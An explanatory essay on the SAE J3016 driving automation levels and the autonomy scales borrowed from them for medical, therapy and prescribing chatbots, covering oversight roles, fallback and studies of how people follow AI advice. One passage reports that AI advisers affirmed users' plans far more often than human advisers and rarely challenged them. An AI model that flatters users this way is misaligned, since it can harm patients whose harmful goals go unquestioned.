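# Autonomy levels for clinical and advisory chatbots, and what they borrow from driving automation

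## What the driving levels define

The SAE levels are six classes of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. They sort a car's automated features by what the human and the machine each do while the feature is running. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, first issued them in January 2014 in document J3016. Since then doctors, psychologists, regulators and AI researchers have copied the idea for software that advises, counsels or prescribes through conversation.

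A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a program that exchanges natural language with a person over several turns, today usually by means of a large language model (a system that has learned to produce text from a very large body of writing). A hospital or regulator might want to use the driving levels, a scale made for cars, to decide how closely someone must watch a chatbot that gives medical advice. Whether they can depends first on what the levels define, which is narrower than everyday talk of "Level 3" or "Level 4" suggests.

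Four systems serve as examples. The first drafts replies for a clinician, who approves or edits each one before it goes out. The second is a chatbot that advises the public on symptoms such as pain or a rash, without a clinician reviewing the advice. The third is a therapy chatbot that talks directly to users about their state of mind. The fourth is an agent, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text, and this one renews prescriptions. SAE wrote J3016 for motor vehicles on public roads, so anyone who wants to place one of these systems on its scale must first find counterparts for its terms.

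J3016 has changed considerably over the years. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) gave detailed definitions only for the top three levels. A ten-year retrospective, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes how the document began by settling engineers' vocabulary and expanded to recognise the roles of humans. SAE International developed a later edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which published a technically equivalent text.

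The standards vendor Nimonik lists a later edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, as the current revision. The new edition keeps the numbers 0 to 5 and rewords the short description of each level. A chatbot scale published before that date can only have borrowed from an earlier edition, so most of the borrowings are best compared with the 2021 definitions.

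### The driving task, its limits and its failures

Everything in J3016 rests on the definition of the dynamic driving task. SAE International starts from a division of driving into three kinds of effort, which it takes from work by J. A. Michon in 1985. Strategic effort is trip planning: whether to go, when, where and by what route. Tactical effort is handling the vehicle in traffic, for example deciding to overtake or choosing a speed. Operational effort consists of the split-second corrections to steering and braking that a practised driver makes without thinking. The dynamic driving task takes in the tactical and operational work and leaves out the strategic. It has six subtasks:

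1. steering;
2. speeding up and slowing down;
3. watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

Engineers group items 3 and 4 as "object and event detection and response", which has been the hard part to automate. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International in 2021 that the industry could automate steering and speed, but not yet with complete detection and response. Waymo's cars now do this within limits, and Božović (2026) treats them as Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

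A feature counts as driving automation only if it performs its share of the driving task on a sustained basis, through successive outside events. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify either, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic. The scale also excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver, which makes it awkward to apply to software that gives advice.

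A feature's operating limits (its "operational design domain" in the standard) are the conditions engineers designed it for. They can include road types, weather, time of day, speed, geography and the presence of lane markings. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. The feature works as designed only when all the conditions are met at once, but a short lapse need not end the trip. A highway feature that needs visible lane lines may use a digital map or the car in front to get across a faded stretch, and hand over to the human only if the lines stay missing for longer. The system determines when a change in conditions is serious enough to act on.

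Fallback is the response when a failure prevents the system from doing its part reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its operating limits. A human who performs the fallback may continue the trip by driving manually. A system that performs it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In SAE International's example of human fallback, a traffic-jam feature on a freeway meets a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who steers around the wreck and drives on, so no minimal risk condition is needed. In its example of system fallback, a driverless car in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

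Driving and falling back are separate abilities, and a system may have only the first. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, reaching a minimal risk condition may mean stopping in the lane, leaving the flow of traffic or returning to a depot. The automated system must still be working to do any of these. If it has lost both its main and backup power, the vehicle may have a cruder last resort that stops it wherever it is. The committee calls this a failure mitigation strategy and excludes it from the levels, because it belongs to the vehicle and acts after the automated system has stopped working. The same last resort can also be used when a human ignores a request to take over.

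### Deriving the six levels

With these terms in hand, three questions yield the whole scale.

A feature is Level 0 if the system does none of the driving task on a sustained basis, Level 1 if it does either the steering or the speed control, and Level 2 if it does both at once. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver still has to watch the road and respond, because the system cannot recognise some events. If the system does the entire driving task, the feature is Level 3, 4 or 5.

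Level 3 differs from Levels 4 and 5 in who performs the fallback. A Level 3 feature relies, at least sometimes, on a human to take over, while Level 4 and Level 5 features must always be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided.

A Level 5 feature differs from a Level 4 feature in having no operating limits. It only has to cope where a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive within its region of the world, so it may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. It also remains Level 5 if the law, rather than a technical limitation, keeps it from crossing a border.

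| Level and name (2021) | What the system does | Role of a person in the vehicle | Role of a person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Nothing on a sustained basis | Driver: does the whole task | Remote driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Driver: does the rest, supervises, takes over at once when necessary | Remote driver |
| 2, partial | Steers and controls speed | Driver: completes the watching and responding, supervises, takes over at once when necessary | Remote driver |
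| 3, conditional | The whole task, within limits | Fallback-ready user: need not watch, must respond to a request or an evident vehicle failure | Remote fallback-ready user |
| 4, high | The whole task and the fallback, within limits | Passenger: no part in driving | Dispatcher or remote assistant |
| 5, full | The whole task and the fallback, without such limits | Passenger: no part in driving | Dispatcher or remote assistant |

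The division of labour and the conditions under which it holds are independent, but SAE International acknowledges that it merged them into one scale for simplicity. As a result, a higher level can be easier to engineer than a lower one. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep out nearly everything that makes driving difficult. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. An accurate description therefore needs both the level and the operating limits, a pairing the standard calls a usage specification. For the agent that renews prescriptions, a pharmacist would likewise need to know both the level and which drugs and patients it applied to.

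The 2026 revision adds the human's role to the short descriptions of the levels. The 2021 names were words of degree (partial, conditional, high, full), which made the scale seem to measure how much automation a car has. SAE International now describes Level 2 as support for both steering and speed under continual driver supervision. Level 3 is automated driving under defined conditions, with a human needed after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, no human needs to drive to mitigate risk. SAE made the change to help readers tell the levels apart, and it warns that the new descriptions are not the definitions.

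### Supervising, standing by and assisting from a distance

J3016 distinguishes three human jobs that are often lumped together as "oversight". One of these, supervising, applies at Levels 1 and 2. The driver monitors both the road and the feature's behaviour, corrects the feature when it acts wrongly and does whatever part of the driving task it leaves undone. The driver may look away briefly, as ordinary drivers do to glance at signs or adjust the radio, but may not wait for an alarm. Wendling told SAE International that General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot were both Level 2 for this reason. She said Super Cruise did not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong, so it used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention.

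At Level 3 the human need only be receptive. SAE International distinguishes this from monitoring by pointing out that a person can notice a telephone ringing without having monitored it. The fallback-ready user may attend to other things but must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond when the system asks them to intervene. They must also respond to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, even if no alert sounds, but they are not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. After issuing a request, the system can go on driving for at least several seconds. Wendling added that handing over makes no sense when a situation is both dangerous and urgent, a principle that Germany had already written into law. The vehicle has to get through such moments by itself and hand over afterwards. Whether people do take over in time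 is an empirical question.

Remote assistance is a separate role, in which a person supplies information and the car does all the driving. For example, a driverless Level 4 car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A person in an operations centre looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. If that person had worked the steering and brakes over a wireless link, it would have been remote driving, which J3016 does not count as driving automation. Wendling applied the distinction to a double-parked vehicle that blocks the lane. A driverless car is Level 3 if someone has to steer it around the vehicle by joystick, and Level 4 if it needs only instructions and makes the manoeuvre itself. The 2021 edition introduced this distinction, which she called one of the thorniest issues the working group had faced.

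Under the standard, a prompt to take over driving is a request to intervene only if safety depends on the human's response. A Level 4 car may prompt its passenger to resume driving as the freeway ends, but this is not a request to intervene, because the car will bring itself to a safe stop if the passenger is asleep.

A clinician on call for the symptom chatbot could have one of three roles. If she has to follow conversations as they happen and step in when an answer is wrong, she is supervising. If she may do other work until the chatbot alerts her, but a patient could come to harm if she does not respond, she resembles the fallback-ready user. She is a remote assistant only if the chatbot can bring the patient to safety without her and her advice merely lets the conversation continue. An organisation could describe all three roles as having a human in the loop, but they differ in how much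 attention they require and in what happens when she is busy.

### Cautions that borrowers often drop

J3016 has been controversial from the start, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its evolution and the criticisms of it. Wendling readily conceded the controversy, but she defended J3016 as at least comprehensive and coherent, even if the convention could have been different. Part of that coherence comes from cautions near the end of the 2021 text, which are easy to lose when someone copies only the numbers.

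The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International says no complete set of tests could identify or verify a feature's level from the outside. Poor performance does not change the level. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it cannot handle is still Level 5, and a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. A prototype that engineers intend as Level 4 does not become Level 2 because a test driver supervises it on the road.

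The human's role likewise follows from the design and the instructions given to the user. If the maker of a symptom chatbot tells users to check every answer with a doctor, then by the logic of J3016 it has given them a supervisor's role, even if hardly any of them check. A level therefore shows what the maker expects of people but not whether they do it or could do it, which is perhaps the most important caution for chatbots.

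The committee also calls the level numbers nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they label the levels without ranking them. Level 4 is not better than Level 2, nor is it necessarily more sophisticated or due to arrive later. This caution is harder to follow than the others, and the 2021 text itself refers to "higher levels" and to a step-wise progression through them. The human's share of the work does shrink from Level 0 to Level 5, but the committee rejects the inference that a smaller human share makes a product better.

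Fractional levels are not allowed either. A feature that can pull over safely in most situations, but not on a bridge without a shoulder, is Level 3, because a human must still be ready to take over on the bridge. Calling it "partial Level 4" or "3.5" would obscure who is responsible for what, which is the one thing the number conveys. Wendling also rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus", which she said describes nothing. A feature that drives but sometimes errs, so that the person must keep paying attention, is Level 2.

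The levels are mutually exclusive, so each driving automation feature has exactly one. Levels apply to features, not vehicles, so one car might offer Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use. Similarly, a single chatbot that explains a leaflet, assesses chest pain and books an appointment could need a separate classification for each function.

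J3016 imposes no requirements. An engineer can use it to classify a feature as Level 3 rather than Level 4, but not to conclude that the feature is unsafe or non-compliant, and the 2026 revision states that it is not a safety standard. Safety rules have to come from elsewhere. In 2026, China published the final text of GB 44721-2026, which TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) describes as the country's first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The regulator there uses the levels to define which systems the rules cover, and the rules set the safety requirements. Similarly, a level in the SAE sense could state who is supposed to watch a medical chatbot, but not how closely they should watch, given what a wrong answer might do to a patient.

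The 2021 text avoids the word "autonomous", although many scales that borrow from it measure autonomy. In robotics and AI research, the word long meant having the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but casual use broadened it to cover anything automated. SAE International objects that this broader use obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside communication or cooperation for important functions, in which case "cooperative" would be more accurate. The legal sense of autonomy, self-government, doesn't fit either, because even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and its users' commands. The committee preferred "driving automation", which names the task that the machine takes over.

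## What counts as the task when a machine talks with people

A driving automation level describes how a human and a machine share a task, so assigning a level requires defining the task first. SAE's committee could start from driving, a familiar activity, but the task of talking with patients is harder to define. A chatbot that answers a parent's question about a child's fever produces sentences, but it may also judge how serious the fever is, prompt some action, or change how the parent copes. Each of these could count as the task, and the choice affects which level the chatbot gets.

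### Four candidates

The narrowest definition of the task is producing the words, and a scale for that already exists. *Transparency in Language Generation* (Edwards, Perrone and Doyle, 2020) sets out six levels of language automation modelled on SAE's levels for driving. The paper is concerned with disclosure, because vague advertising and press reports can mislead people about how much of a text a machine produced. A text's level depends on who wrote the words and who selected the ones that the reader sees.

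- **Level 0:** a human writes and selects everything, perhaps with a spell checker.
- **Level 1:** a human has written every line in advance and software presents the lines automatically, as in a telephone menu or a scripted chatbot.
- **Level 2:** human and software share the writing. Software may fill slots in human-written templates, or a person may build a text word by word from a predictive keyboard's suggestions.
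- **Level 3:** software writes and a human mainly selects. A contributor to The Economist worked this way in 2019, when he put questions to the language model GPT-2, received several answers to each and chose which to publish.
- **Level 4:** software writes and selects without supervision, within one domain, such as a text adventure game.
- **Level 5:** software does the same on any topic and in any kind of conversation. No system could do this in 2020, but general-purpose chatbots now do. One that a developer confines to a single purpose becomes Level 4.

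On this scale, the tool that drafts replies for a clinician is Level 3, and the symptom and therapy chatbots are Level 4 if they run on a language model. The human picks every output at Level 3 of this scale, which is closer to the supervising driver of SAE's Level 2. SAE's Level 3 lets the driver attend to other things until the system prompts them to take over.

A therapy chatbot that delivers only lines a psychologist wrote in advance is Level 1, yet it talks to patients when no clinician is available, as a Level 4 program does. Readers can use the scale to tell who wrote a chatbot's words, but a hospital could not use it to decide who should monitor the conversation. Edwards and colleagues also caution that a level need not correspond to the quality or usefulness of a system's output.

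Clinical judgement, or deciding what is wrong and what should happen next, is closer to what a supervisor would need to check. All four test systems take part in it. The drafting tool proposes a judgement, and the clinician makes the final decision. The symptom chatbot suggests possible causes and a course of action. The therapy chatbot has to decide whether to offer comfort, ask a question or challenge the user, and has to recognise remarks that signal danger. The prescription agent has to decide whether a renewal is still safe.

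Carrying out the action is the nearest match to steering and braking. The prescription agent issues the renewal itself, while the symptom chatbot only talks, and the patient then goes to hospital or stays in bed. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so judgement and action almost coincide.

SAE's levels classify who does the work, regardless of the result. They therefore don't fit the broadest definition of the task, which is to achieve the result therapy aims for, change in the patient. Patients also contribute to their own recovery, even if only by taking their medication, so under this definition a human would always do part of the task and no therapy chatbot could rise above Level 2.

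| System | Producing the words | Reaching the judgement | Carrying out the action | Bringing about change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Software writes, clinician selects and edits | Software proposes, clinician settles | Clinician sends the reply | Patient, with the clinician's help |
| Symptom chatbot | Software | Software proposes, patient settles | Patient | Patient, with any later care |
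| Therapy chatbot | Software | Software, from what the patient discloses | Software, by talking | Patient and software together |
| Prescription agent | Software, but the wording matters little | Software | Software | The drug, if the patient takes it |

Even when software makes the judgement, it seldom does all the work that leads to it. A car has its own sensors, but a chatbot depends on the patient for most of its information. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through written medical scenarios, naming the likely conditions and choosing among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models. When the researchers gave a model the full scenario, it named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average.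 In conversation with participants, the models did so in only 66% to 73% of cases.

Part of the loss came from what people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, users began with only partial information, and 7 of those users later added to it. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but it would still have to ask users for the missing information. In driving terms, the patient does some of the detection without training, whereas a doctor takes a history because patients may not realise which symptoms matter.

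When deciding who should watch a chatbot, it is most useful to define the task as the judgement and any action that follows from it, provided the definition also states who supplies the information. The chatbot's words matter for disclosure, and change in the patient matters for finding out whether the treatment works.

### The objection from systems that only inform

A defender of the driving standard could reject the exercise at this point, because SAE International leaves systems that only inform, alert or warn out of its scale. Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

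1. A feature has a level above 0 only if it performs part or all of the driving task on a sustained basis.
2. A system that only informs, alerts or warns performs none of the task, because it does not directly affect the vehicle's motion.
3. It also leaves the driver's role unchanged, since the driver still has everything to do.
4. A chatbot that only advises does no more than inform a person, who then decides and acts.
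5. So a chatbot that only advises has no level above 0, however good its advice.

SAE International's examples include lane-departure warnings, blind-spot warnings and oil-pressure displays. A car can have all of them and still be Level 0. The objection doesn't apply to the prescription agent, which acts, to the drafting tool, which takes over work a clinician would otherwise do, or to the therapy chatbot, if its conversation is the treatment. It is harder to decide whether the objection applies to the symptom chatbot.

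A symptom chatbot can meet the "sustained" condition in the first premise, since it can keep revising its advice as the patient reports new symptoms. Whether the second premise applies depends on the task. The chatbot takes none of the action but does much of the judging, whereas a blind-spot light leaves the driver to judge whether to change lanes.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because someone who advises a layperson may in effect be deciding for them. If a patient acts on advice that they cannot assess and have nobody else to check, the outcome depends on the chatbot's output just as it would if the chatbot had made the decision. US device law makes a related distinction, based on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

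Satellite navigation poses a problem for this reply. A driver in a strange city may obey every instruction, yet SAE International still counts choosing the route as the driver's task, even when software partly automates it, so obedience by itself doesn't transfer a task. But the driver can see that a road is closed and refuse to turn into it, while a layperson who reads that a headache is harmless has no comparable way to check.

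J3016 also supports the reply to some extent. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 feature must be qualified to drive, and instructions alone cannot qualify anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer could not make a patient responsible for catching clinical errors just by printing a warning under the chat window, because a patient without medical knowledge is not qualified to catch them.

### Whether people treat advice as a decision

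The reply depends on three empirical claims, which are unevenly supported. The best supported is that laypeople are poor at telling good medical advice from bad. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that lay readers could be satisfied and persuaded by answers that physicians would label inaccurate. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so their selections were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

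*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted moral advice from AI less often when the system justified it badly. This is evidence against blind obedience, but judging advice by its justification would not catch a well-argued error.

Whether people act on the advice is less settled. The largest figures come from Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents. Participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The share was 62% among people with the most severe problems and stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. However, 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice,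 and all these figures are self-reported. The results show that people readily act on a chatbot's suggestions, but not that they give up their own judgement to it.

Bean and colleagues found that participants using a language model did not consistently adopt its correct suggestions, and chose the right course of action no more often than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People who consulted ChatGPT-5.5 rated their adviser as far more trustworthy and convincing than people who consulted another person did. Yet average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

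So trust in an adviser is poor evidence that people will follow its advice. But the donation experiment is a weak guide to medicine, because a donation has no correct answer that an expert could supply. When they recommended an amount, the two kinds of adviser also gave nearly the same figure, about £36 on average, so their advice was unlikely to produce different donations.

The remaining condition is that nobody checks the advice before the person acts. In a poll by the US health policy organisation KFF (2026), 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who had used it for mental health advice, 42% did. Many users therefore had no professional check, although the poll did not establish whether they acted on the advice.

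Advice about whether to see a doctor is a special case because a user who follows it may never see a clinician who could catch a mistake. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that 29% of US chatbot users use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor or other provider. PBS interviewed one such user, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and consults chatbots to decide whether to take time off for an appointment or monitor an ailment. Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14% of people in a Gallup survey had skipped a doctor's visit because of information from AI.

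These cases suggest that some of a symptom chatbot's answers are closer to decisions than others. "See a doctor today" is advice in SAE's sense, since a professional will make the next judgement, but "This can wait" is closer to a decision, because a patient who accepts it may see nobody. The strongest evidence for the reply would come from a study that recorded what patients intended to do before the conversation, varied the advice within safe limits, and then tracked what they did and whether anyone intervened. Counting how many people say they followed the advice cannot separate the chatbot's influence from plans they already had.

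### Clinician, patient and developer

If advice can work as a decision, the question is who performs which part of the work. SAE International defines a driver in these terms, as a person who performs part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. It discourages the phrase "the driver has control" because "control" has too many technical, legal and popular meanings.

With the drafting tool, the clinician is clearly the driver and the patient resembles a passenger. With the prescription agent, the clinic that deploys it resembles a dispatcher, and a pharmacist or doctor may also have a role if the agent requests help. The symptom chatbot fits less well because its user holds parts of the driver and passenger roles at once. The user reports the symptoms, decides whether to accept the advice, carries it out and bears the harm if it is wrong. J3016 treats driver and passenger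 as roles that do not overlap, though one person may hold them in turn during a trip.

A clinician may also be involved without ever seeing the conversation. In a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot could not prescribe or order anything, and only 17% of the patients with access used it. Even so, across all patients with access, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share with diagnostic testing rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Among patients who used the chatbot, the researchers estimate a fall of 27 points and a rise of 16.

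This suggests that a chatbot's advice can influence prescribing, but not that the chatbot had taken over the decision, since doctors still wrote every prescription. The effects appeared mostly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. The chatbot seems to have worked by changing what patients knew and asked for.

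The developer also influenced the advice. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. They attribute the difference to guardrails, the limits developers build into a model's behaviour, and to the fear of legal liability that motivates them. OpenAI's published guidelines listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. The experiment is stronger evidence of the slant in the advice than of the motive for it, because caution about antibiotics is also sound medicine where doctors overprescribe them.

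J3016 does not count developers among its human users. Engineers who program a car to keep a long following distance are designing the feature, and this does not make them drivers. The same distinction works for chatbots, but a design choice about advice can shift thousands of consultations in one direction without anyone taking part in them having chosen it.

A chatbot's design only partly determines its advice. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, its suggestions averaged £36.70 because it accommodated what the user already preferred. The developer, the model and the user all shaped the advice. Looking for a single driver would hide that, so a description of a chatbot should state separately who sets its limits, who supplies the facts, who reaches the judgement and who acts.

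### The case against the driving comparison

Some psychologists think the comparison with driving is fundamentally misleading. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster et al., 2026) argues that psychotherapy needs its own classification and proposes five stages based on technical ability. Several of the paper's reasons concern the division of roles, while others show only that therapy is hard to automate.

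Their central point is that a driver becomes a passive passenger at Level 4, but a therapy patient must never be passive, because treatment works through the patient's own effort. A good therapy chatbot would therefore make its user more active as it improved. This is correct about therapy, but it confuses taking part in treatment with supervising it. Patients of human therapists also work hard, yet they don't supervise the therapist. A patient could be fully engaged in an exercise while the software alone chose and conducted it. The argument only rules out defining the automated task as producing change in the patient.

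A car's cameras work just as well when its passenger is uncooperative, but a patient who withholds suicidal thoughts deprives a therapy chatbot of the information it most needs. An engaged patient therefore does part of the detecting, and J3016 gives passengers no comparable role.

Schuster and colleagues also contrast the information that cars and conversations involve. A self-driving car may take in a terabyte of sensor data an hour and must react within milliseconds. Speech amounts to far less than a gigabyte an hour and arrives slowly, but its meaning is ambiguous, and a therapist has to keep track of hidden motives and relationships over months. These differences affect how hard the software is to build but not its level, which SAE assigns without regard to difficulty. Speed matters to the roles only because a slow conversation may leave time to consult a human, which a car about to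 hit something does not have.

The third argument is that a highly autonomous chatbot can do patients little good. A simple program may talk to people for weeks without human help and have only modest clinical effects, so Schuster and colleagues would rate systems' autonomy and effectiveness on separate axes. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, for example, most participants reported following GPT-4o's advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being compared with people who had chatted about hobbies.

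The two proposed axes are sensible, but they do not separate therapy from driving, since SAE International also does not infer merit from a level. Failure is harder to notice in therapy. Passengers can tell when a car has not reached the address, while a patient who feels no better after a month may have had poor treatment, a stubborn illness or too little time. A high level may therefore mislead buyers of therapy software more than buyers of cars.

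Schuster and colleagues suggest that guided internet therapy might already count as a form of Level 4, with the human guide in the position of a remote operator for a driverless taxi. This therapy delivers a mostly fixed course online with a little human support, sometimes only when the patient asks, and they cite evidence that its results are comparable to face-to-face treatment. Under J3016, however, it would be Level 4 only if the program could recognise a crisis and bring the patient to safety without the guide, even if crises were rare. Average treatment results don't show whether a program can do this.

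### Who chooses the destination

J3016 excludes trip planning from the driving task, so people still choose the destination. SAE International allows a fleet's software to select destinations and plan routes, but only for purposes that a human dispatcher or an organisation has defined. People also set the goals when a remote assistant revises them for a driverless car.

In counselling, the system can also influence the person's goals. People often arrive unsure what they want, or wanting things that conflict, and helping them sort this out is part of the work. Schuster and colleagues expect even an elementary therapy system to use standard techniques such as goal setting. They expect more advanced systems to handle implicit or contradictory goals, and they list motivational interviewing, confrontation, nudging and shaping among the methods software might use to guide a patient. A chatbot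 that does these things takes part in the strategic effort that J3016 reserves for the user.

Some influence on goals may outlast the conversation. Chen and colleagues found that, in the months after the hospital experiment, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have diagnostic tests, although the effect on prescriptions had faded. They call this evidence suggestive. It would fit a change in what patients seek from their doctors, rather than help with a goal they already had.

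A chatbot can also fail by not questioning a user's goals. Maier and colleagues found that 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the user was doing or planning, compared with 47% of human advisers, and that advisers of both kinds almost never challenged the user outright. Agreement does little harm when someone is dividing a lottery prize, but a therapist sometimes has to question a plan, for example when a patient with an eating disorder asks for help losing weight. A chatbot that treated that goal as fixed, as J3016's division of labour treats a destination, would harm the patient.

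An autonomy level for a counselling system would therefore need to state which goals the user brings, which ones the software may propose or contest, and whether a clinician has to agree to a change. The prescription agent needs much less of this, because a prescriber has already chosen the treatment and the agent decides only whether to continue it.

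## Autonomy scales for health, therapy and legal advice systems

Several groups have published autonomy scales for software that advises or treats people, and most of them refer to the driving levels. None of the scales covers everything that matters in a consultation: who sets the limits, who supplies the facts, who reaches the judgement and who acts. Each covers only one or two of these, or measures something else, such as how skilled the software is. A chatbot's level can therefore vary from scale to scale, and chatbots with the same level number can work under very different arrangements.

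Three forms of supervision are useful for comparing these scales. In prior review, a human approves or edits each output before it takes effect. In takeover on request, a qualified human need not watch but must respond when the system sends a request. In later audit, a human checks all outputs or a sample after they have taken effect. Steering a car happens too fast for prior review, but a message to a patient can usually wait for approval.

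### Who decides and who stands by

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020), in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, thought the usual split between assistive and fully autonomous software was too coarse. They kept the two groups and graded the software within them, on levels that run up to 5, according to three sources of risk:

- who is responsible for monitoring medical events and responding to them
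- which backup decision-maker is expected and available
- how specific the intended medical field, health system and patient population are

These correspond closely to watching and responding, fallback, and operating limits in J3016. At Level 3 a clinician is the backup operator, so liability for an error would depend on whether the software or the clinician caused it. A Level 5 system would work in any medical setting. Bitterman and colleagues thought this unlikely in the near term because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for every new field and population.

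Bitterman and colleagues' criterion includes the word "available", which goes beyond J3016, where the fallback role is assigned by design. A hospital that took the criterion literally would also have to check whether anyone is free to answer at night. Their concern was risk, and *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary on a Harvard website, describes the model as a way to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

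*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) focuses on how humans and software reach a decision together and who is responsible for it. It covers clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations about a particular person's care. It illustrates each level of autonomy with a drug-dosing example and a car example.

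- **Level 0:** standard care, without AI.
- **Level 1:** the software suggests a treatment. The clinician may look at the suggestion or ignore it, and decides.
- **Level 2:** the software changes the dose while a doctor continually checks and can take over.
- **Level 3:** the software changes the dose without continuous oversight and alerts a human when it is very uncertain.
- **Level 4:** the software changes the dose and has no human backup.

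Responsibility lies with the human up to Level 2 and with the "AI" from Level 3. But a program cannot pay damages or lose a medical licence. A doctor can learn from the "AI" entry that she is no longer responsible, but not whether responsibility has passed to the developer or the hospital.

The driving examples in Festor and colleagues' scale do not match SAE's numbering. They put satellite navigation at Level 1, but SAE would put a car with only that feature at Level 0. Their Level 2 example, lane-following with the driver's hands on the wheel, would be SAE Level 1 or 2. The higher levels agree better. On both scales, a human must take over from a Level 3 system on request, and a Level 4 system must handle every situation within its defined scope. Festor and colleagues' scale has no equivalent of SAE's Level 5. In 2021 they considered Level 4 unrealistic for both cars and drug dosing, but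 Waymo's driverless cars have since shown that it is achievable for cars.

Level 3 software also has to recognise when its output may be wrong, because nobody is watching it, and the human's reply must come soon enough to be useful. Among the medical examples, software that detects strokes on brain scans and alerts doctors is Level 1, a system that adjusts sedation while an anaesthetist supervises is Level 2, and a ventilator that weans patients off breathing support by itself is Level 3.

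Festor and colleagues expected failures at Level 1 to do little harm, because a clinical team can work without the software, just as a driver can follow road signs when the navigation fails. That is reasonable for a hospital but doubtful for someone at home with a symptom chatbot and nobody else to ask.

Two systems at the same level may also need very different evidence of safety. Festor and colleagues compare software trained to reproduce labelled answers, such as a diagnosis from a scan, with software trained by reinforcement learning, which learns a sequence of decisions by maximising a long-run reward. Their example of reinforcement learning, the AI Clinician, recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors have not agreed on a best treatment to check its recommendations against, and developers cannot let it experiment on patients.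 A dose may also raise blood pressure at once but harm the kidneys days later.

In February 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that evaluates health technology, published four levels for prescribing, with high blood pressure as the example. The levels sort tools by the degree of human oversight. PHTI drew on a workshop it held in Washington in November 2025 with health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies.

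- **Level 1, assistive:** a device displays blood pressure trends and the clinician decides whether to change the medication.
- **Level 2, semi-autonomous:** the software recommends a change or flags an out-of-range reading, and a clinician must approve.
- **Level 3, supervised autonomy:** the software tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm. Clinicians intervene only if a patient crosses a safety threshold.
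- **Level 4, full autonomy:** the software starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight.

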